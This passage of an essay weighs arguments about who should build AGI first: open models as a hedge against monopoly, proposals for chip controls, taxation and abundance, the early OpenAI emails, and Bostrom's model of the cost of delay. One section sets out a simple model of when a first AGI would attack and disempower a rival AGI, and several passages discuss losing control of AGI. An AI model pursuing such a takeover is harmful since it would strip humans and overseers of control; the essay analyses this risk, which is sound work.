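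The best reply is a more modest claim, that open models can be a worthwhile hedge against monopoly even if they sometimes fail to prevent it. CoinGape reports that Buterin has called open models that run on consumer hardware "an important hedge" against concentrated power. Open models already limit what leading firms can charge and give those firms' customers an alternative. They would also leave outsiders better prepared if a leader pulled ahead slowly. Restricting them would immediately remove these benefits and make a monopoly more likely in the cases where openness could have prevented it.

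### Public ownership and regulation

Some people who fear a monopoly think open release leaves the most important things under private control. Scott argues that it gives the public access to a company's product but no ownership of the data centres and no say in what the company builds next. He wants communities and workers to share in those decisions, which even a fully open-source model would not let them do. He includes the people who label data, who often see disturbing material for low pay.

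Konwinski prefers a publicly supported "research commons", with enough chips and staff for scientists to work near the frontier without joining a private company. He compares it with the early internet, whose designers kept its basic rules open so that anyone could build on them. The internet was cheaper to join than frontier AI, since a newcomer needed only a computer and a connection. A commons would have to buy chips every year, so it would depend on continued funding from governments and donors.

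Regulation's main attraction is that it can cover models nobody has released. A government could inspect a leader's internal systems, stop it from buying its rivals, or require it to share access on fair terms. None of this depends on the leader's generosity or on how quickly open developers catch up. The danger is that the largest companies will help write the rules. Scott, who does not favor deregulation, warns that expensive testing and reporting could exclude universities and small developers while the biggest firms absorb the cost.

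A government can also become the monopolist. Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and expects any ordinary safety law to exempt them. So if liability rules were not enough, he would restrict hardware rather than particular companies. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. In an emergency, withholding that approval could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Nobody could approve one chip without approving all of them, so a government could not quietly exempt its own.

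A leader with ten times as many chips as its rival would keep that ratio after an equal cut, but its research would slow. If capability then doubled every six months instead of every month, open models a few months behind would again offer some protection against a monopoly. The plan requires the United States and China to buy chips that outsiders can switch off, which goes far beyond anything the two governments have agreed to.

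## What utopians expect, and whether it matters who is first

Open-source accelerationists want to stop any single actor from owning AGI. Some utopians think ownership will matter much less, because AGI will create so much wealth that almost everyone will benefit, whoever builds it. Other utopians also hope for abundance but expect that who enjoys it will depend on the first actor's values. Anyone who holds this second view has a strong reason to race, or to help someone they trust win.

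### Abundance whoever comes first

In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman predicted that AI would take over more and more of people's work and make goods and services much cheaper. In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), he expected the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of the electricity that runs it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, speaks of "radical abundance". One of his examples is fresh water, which countries can already make from seawater, but only by using a lot of energy. If AI helped to make fusion power work, water would be cheap and countries would have one less thing to fight over.

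The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, expects the gains to spread. He argues that a new technology is expensive and works badly at first, so only the rich buy it, but that it is cheap by the time it works well. Mobile phones followed this pattern.

The position rests on four premises:

- AGI vastly increases the supply of goods, energy and medical treatment.
- People mostly need things that AI can make cheaper.
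- The gains reach people who don't own the AI.
- Nobody uses the AI to subjugate others, and people keep control of it.

The third premise is the weakest. Phones became cheap because many manufacturers competed for customers who had wages to spend. Competition between developers has made AI cheaper too. An actor with a decisive economic advantage would face no such competition, and if its AI had replaced most workers, few people would have wages to spend on its products.

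### When output grows tenfold

Suppose the world produces 100 units of goods and services a year, and nearly all of it goes to ordinary people. If AGI raises output to 1,000 units but one owner gets 99 percent of it, everyone else would share 10 units, about a tenth of what they had before. Lower prices wouldn't change this, because the units measure the goods and services people receive, whatever they cost.

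| Growth in output | Everyone else's share | What they have in total (100 before AGI) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1 percent | 10 |
| Tenfold | 10 percent | 100 |
| Tenfold | 50 percent | 500 |
| Hundredfold | 1 percent | 100 |

Everyone else gains only if their share of output is larger than one divided by the factor by which output grows. Growth alone can make up for a tiny share, but it may take a long time. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats an earlier suggestion that AI could allow growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. At those rates, output would take 13 to 24 years to grow tenfold and twice as long to grow a hundredfold.

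Everyone else could ignore the owner, trade among themselves and still produce their old 100 units, but only if they kept the necessary land, energy and materials. A much richer owner can outbid them for all three. People who own land would profit from selling it, but people who rent their homes and live on wages would have nothing to sell. Amodei also doubts that trade with AI would protect wages. Even if people were still relatively good at some tasks, hiring them might not be worth the trouble when AI is thousands of times as productive.

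Sharing the gains would cost the owner little. A tax of 10 percent on the owner's 990 units would raise 99 and bring everyone else's total to 109, slightly more than they had before AGI. But the tax would be hard to collect. Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for ordinary people, who lose their leverage if AI does their work. An owner that also no longer needs human soldiers could refuse to pay, and windfall clauses are hard to enforce for the same reason.

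Altman's 2021 essay proposed that the United States tax large companies and private land at 2.5 percent of their value each year and share the proceeds among its adult citizens. He estimated that each might receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. Citizens of other countries, such as Nigeria and Bangladesh, would receive nothing, so under this plan it matters a great deal which country the richest AI companies are based in.

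Altman and Hassabis predict abundance, but neither claims that it will spread by itself. Altman warns against concentrated control of superintelligence, and Hassabis has called fair distribution a political question. They are therefore hoping that politics will spread the abundance, and being first matters less only if that happens.

Amodei is less hopeful that it will. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of American output in the late nineteenth century, which would be about $600 billion today. In January Amodei put Elon Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion, before AI had had most of its economic effect. He can imagine AI and chip companies with combined revenue of $3 trillion a year and a value of $30 trillion, and personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He recommends progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies, and warns billionaires that they will get a badly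 designed tax if they don't help to design a good one.

Amodei and Anthropic's other founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommends the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. The pledge may do a great deal of good, but donors choose whom to help, while a tax gives that choice to a government. A world that relied on such gifts would therefore depend heavily on who became rich. Daily Maverick (2024) noted that Amodei was already worried about inequality but optimistic that people would want to share, though its reviewer was less optimistic.

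Even a generous leader can't make another country rich just by giving it access to a model. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* asks what any country, including the United States, would need to enjoy the benefits as fast as Amodei imagines. A country without reliable electricity or enough clinics would gain little from an AI-designed drug until somebody manufactured and delivered it.

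### A good actor first

The second group of utopians accepts most of the argument that the first actor to reach AGI wins, and concludes that the winner needs to be good. They don't expect competition to spread the benefits.

Yudkowsky, who now campaigns against building superintelligence, once planned to build it. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and soon argued that a small team should create a "Friendly AI" before anyone careless built an unfriendly one. In 2004 he proposed that the AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". He meant it partly to give people less reason to fight over who built the AI, since in principle every competent team would get the same result.

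The plan depended on solving a technical problem that nobody has solved. Arc reports that Yudkowsky now puts the odds of doom at 99.5 percent and wants an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier research, though he still holds the utopian view that a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable. He no longer accepts premise 6, that the first actor controls its AI.

Bostrom has considered a benevolent singleton, a single authority that could prevent wars and arms races and make sure that no one builds a catastrophic weapon. But if it had bad values or made a serious mistake, no rival would be left to correct it. In *Superintelligence* he proposed that developers accept a "common good principle" and build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that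 everyone alive at the time should get some share of the benefit, because everyone will have been exposed to the risk. This is a better reason for sharing than generosity, since it gives people who never invested in AI a claim to compensation.

Amodei's version is the most political. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he hoped that AI would bring decades of progress in biology within a few years, and that a coalition of democracies would use its lead in AI to gain military superiority and then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries. According to *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, the coalition's adversaries would eventually do best to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

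In his 2026 essay, he argues that it matters who is first. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, working in one country's data centres. If other countries had nothing comparable, a war against them would be like one between humans and mice. Each generation of AI also helps to build the next, so the leader might pull further ahead. He wants to deny China chips and chipmaking tools so that the democracies get there first, with time to spare for safety.

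This position needs more than the first one does:

- The first actor gains a lead that others can't soon close.
- People can tell in advance which actor would use it well.
- That actor stays good once nobody can restrain it.
- It controls its AI and shares the benefits.

Countries that accepted Amodei's bargain would have to trust the coalition to keep its promises after they had stopped competing. They might reasonably ask for something they could keep, such as their own data centres, but that would reduce the lead on which the bargain depends. *The AGI Entente Delusion*, by the physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark, rejects the strategy altogether as fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to control AGI, so the coalition could build it first and still lose control of it.

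### The OpenAI emails

OpenAI's founders faced the question of whom to trust almost from the start. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought Hassabis's company, DeepMind, in 2014. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made many of their emails public.

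By September 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, but pointed out that the structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, and they replied that his behaviour in the negotiations suggested otherwise. In the same email they told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement and asked why he wanted so much to be chief executive.

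Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. The fear that one company would control AGI had therefore led, within eight years, to three more companies trying to build it. This may have made a monopoly less likely, but it also intensified the race.

The emails are good evidence that benevolence is hard to judge. The founders knew one another well, had read the same arguments and had the same stated goal, yet they couldn't agree on which of them was safe to put in charge, and outsiders have much less information to judge by.

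### Who decides which actor is good

Suppose five developers each think there is an 80 percent chance that they are the best actor to have AGI first. Only one of them can be the best, so their probabilities should add up to at most 100 percent, but they add up to 400. On average they are at least four times too confident. Each may still be sincere, and each will see a rival's lead as a danger to the world, which is how the "saviour premium" in Tan's model makes careful people race.

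Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes this criticism on his website Keep the Future Human. He writes that "each racer is banking on being the best holder of that power", and that companies and countries are both wrong to think so because no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence. Altman has acknowledged part of the problem. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes his remark that the philosophy of "being the one to control AGI" has a "ring of power" dynamic, a reference to the ring in Tolkien's novels that corrupts those who want to use it for good.

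Amodei would put limits on the good actors too. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way that doesn't make them more like their autocratic enemies. He would completely rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He is cautious about autonomous weapons, because a drone army might let a handful of people seize power without anyone else's cooperation. Among the actors to worry about, he ranks democracies second, after China's government, and AI companies fourth.

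Current Affairs accuses Amodei of a "shockingly simplistic" view in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies. The accusation overlooks the limits he proposes, but the article also objects that he is refining a dangerous power for an American government that has just invaded one country and is trying to starve another. Amodei's plan does not adequately address this objection, because his limits work only if the government in charge accepts them, and he concedes that some democracies are already losing their safeguards.

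He also thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough for AI companies. They could promise publicly not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. Such promises would help outsiders notice a breach. In February he told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident", according to Fortune (2026). He still hasn't given up the lead, which he believes would then go to someone worse.

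### Many AGIs instead of one

Ben Goertzel, a utopian who helped to popularise the term AGI, runs the decentralised AI project SingularityNET. In an interview for John Koetsier's TechFirst podcast, he named four contenders: China's government and companies, the American government, large American technology firms, and an open, decentralised network. He would rather rely on the network than choose a trustworthy owner. He sees "every reason to believe" that people can create AGI that is well disposed towards them, though he admits nobody knows how much people's actions now will affect the result.

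Goertzel is therefore an open-source accelerationist as well as a utopian, and his plan has the same two weaknesses as the other accelerationists' plans, misuse and a shortage of chips.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a different reason to prefer many AGIs to one. Suppose each AGI has a 10 percent chance of having values that suit humanity. If a single AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will have such values, and people may be able to form alliances with some of the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many AGIs would be safer than one, unless the AGIs fight long wars with human casualties.

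The argument depends on the AGIs having different values. If each of 20 AGIs independently has a 10 percent chance of suiting humanity, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent (1 − 0.9^20). If developers train all 20 with the same methods, they may all have the same flaw, and the chance falls towards 10 percent. One friendly AGI among 20 might also be too weak to protect anyone.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work out when a single AGI would take over. In their simplest model, the first AGI attacks as soon as it can and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first wins if

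attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes six months to prepare and a defence takes three. If the second AGI arrives four months after the first, its defence is ready in month seven, which is too late. If it arrives two months after, its defence is ready in month five and it survives. Keeping developers at similar levels of progress and working on faster defences therefore both make a single winner less likely. If an attack takes less time to prepare than a defence, the first AGI wins however short the lag. The model ignores bargaining and assumes that the first AGI wants to disempower the second, so it describes a dangerous case rather than a typical one.

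### The people who never agreed to it

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement and now criticises it, objects to both utopian positions because the public has not consented to either. In Truthdig, Torres cites Altman's 2016 statement to The New Yorker that OpenAI planned to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI never created the board, and the people who bear the risk still have no vote. Torres calls the statement a lie, but OpenAI dropping the plan would explain it equally well.

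Torres adds that utopias always exclude somebody, and expects this one to exclude humanity, because its supporters want to replace people with digital "posthumans". The evidence for this is stronger for Musk than for Amodei. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) cites an October post in which Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program whose only job is to start a larger one, so the worry is reasonable. Torres also quotes Amodei as proclaiming that superintelligence will let people radically modify their biology and perhaps upload their minds, but Amodei mentions these possibilities in a chapter on risks and calls the dangers of uploading "disquieting".

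Torres thinks the public would probably vote to end the project, and cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. People can be concerned about AI without supporting a ban, so the survey doesn't show how such a vote would go, but it does show that the companies can't assume the public's consent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reaches a similar conclusion without rejecting AI. In *AI's High-Stakes Risks for Democracy*, published in Journal of Democracy, he warns that a few individuals controlling superhuman AI would contradict "the very principle of democracy".

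The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticises the promise of abundance. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will supposedly solve everything can be used to justify any expense or harm today. Eric Schmidt, for example, dismissed concerns about AI's energy use by saying that people weren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so AI had a better chance. The institute replies that climate change is hard to solve largely because countries must cooperate and pay for solutions, and better AI won't do either for them. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticises companies' warnings of doom too, calling them "politics masked as predictions".

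To support its doubts about the technology, the institute cites a 2025 survey of members of an AI research association, in which 84 percent of respondents thought that the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for AGI. Models have since improved so much that the survey is now weak evidence. The institute's political point still holds, because a government that neglects a problem while waiting for AGI does harm whether or not AGI arrives. Utopians can fairly answer that technology sometimes makes political problems easier, since countries argue less about clean energy once it is cheaper than coal.

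### The human cost of delay

The utopians' best reply to all these critics is that waiting kills people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to heart surgery that might kill a patient who would certainly die without it.

In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, their risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

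(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33 percent.

The model counts only the interests of people already alive. Extinction is a much greater loss if future generations also count, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could then be worthwhile. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom says he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered, but thinks it belongs in a fuller one.

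The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he does not analyze this. Suppose only a tenth of people get to live 1,400 years and the rest still live 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the acceptable risk falls from 97 to 77 percent. For the other nine-tenths, any risk is too high, because they could die in a catastrophe and would gain nothing from success. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence soonest, since they have the least to lose and the most to gain. That is true only if they can get the treatment, and the poor are the most likely to go without it.

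The harm from delay is also a weak reason for any particular developer to race. If the leader stopped and a rival four months behind took its place, the world would get AGI four months later. About 170,000 people die each day, so the delay would lead to at most about 21 million deaths, and the true number would be much lower because new treatments take years to test and distribute. Raising the probability of a catastrophe that killed all 8.3 billion people by a quarter of a percentage point would also add about 21 million expected deaths. A leader should therefore be willing to lose four months if this makes AGI even slightly safer, but not if the rival that takes over is more careless.

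Bostrom advises developers to reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that they can learn most about its safety once they have the system to study. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military projects or to less careful countries, or create a powerful enforcement agency that never gives up its authority.

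He treats the world as a single decision-maker in his calculations, although he admits nobody has that much control. With rivals only weeks behind, a leader can't pause for months and stay in front unless the rivals pause too. Without an agreement to pause, people who hope for abundance have good reason to care who is first, because the first actor will decide whether anyone takes the time to make AGI safe.
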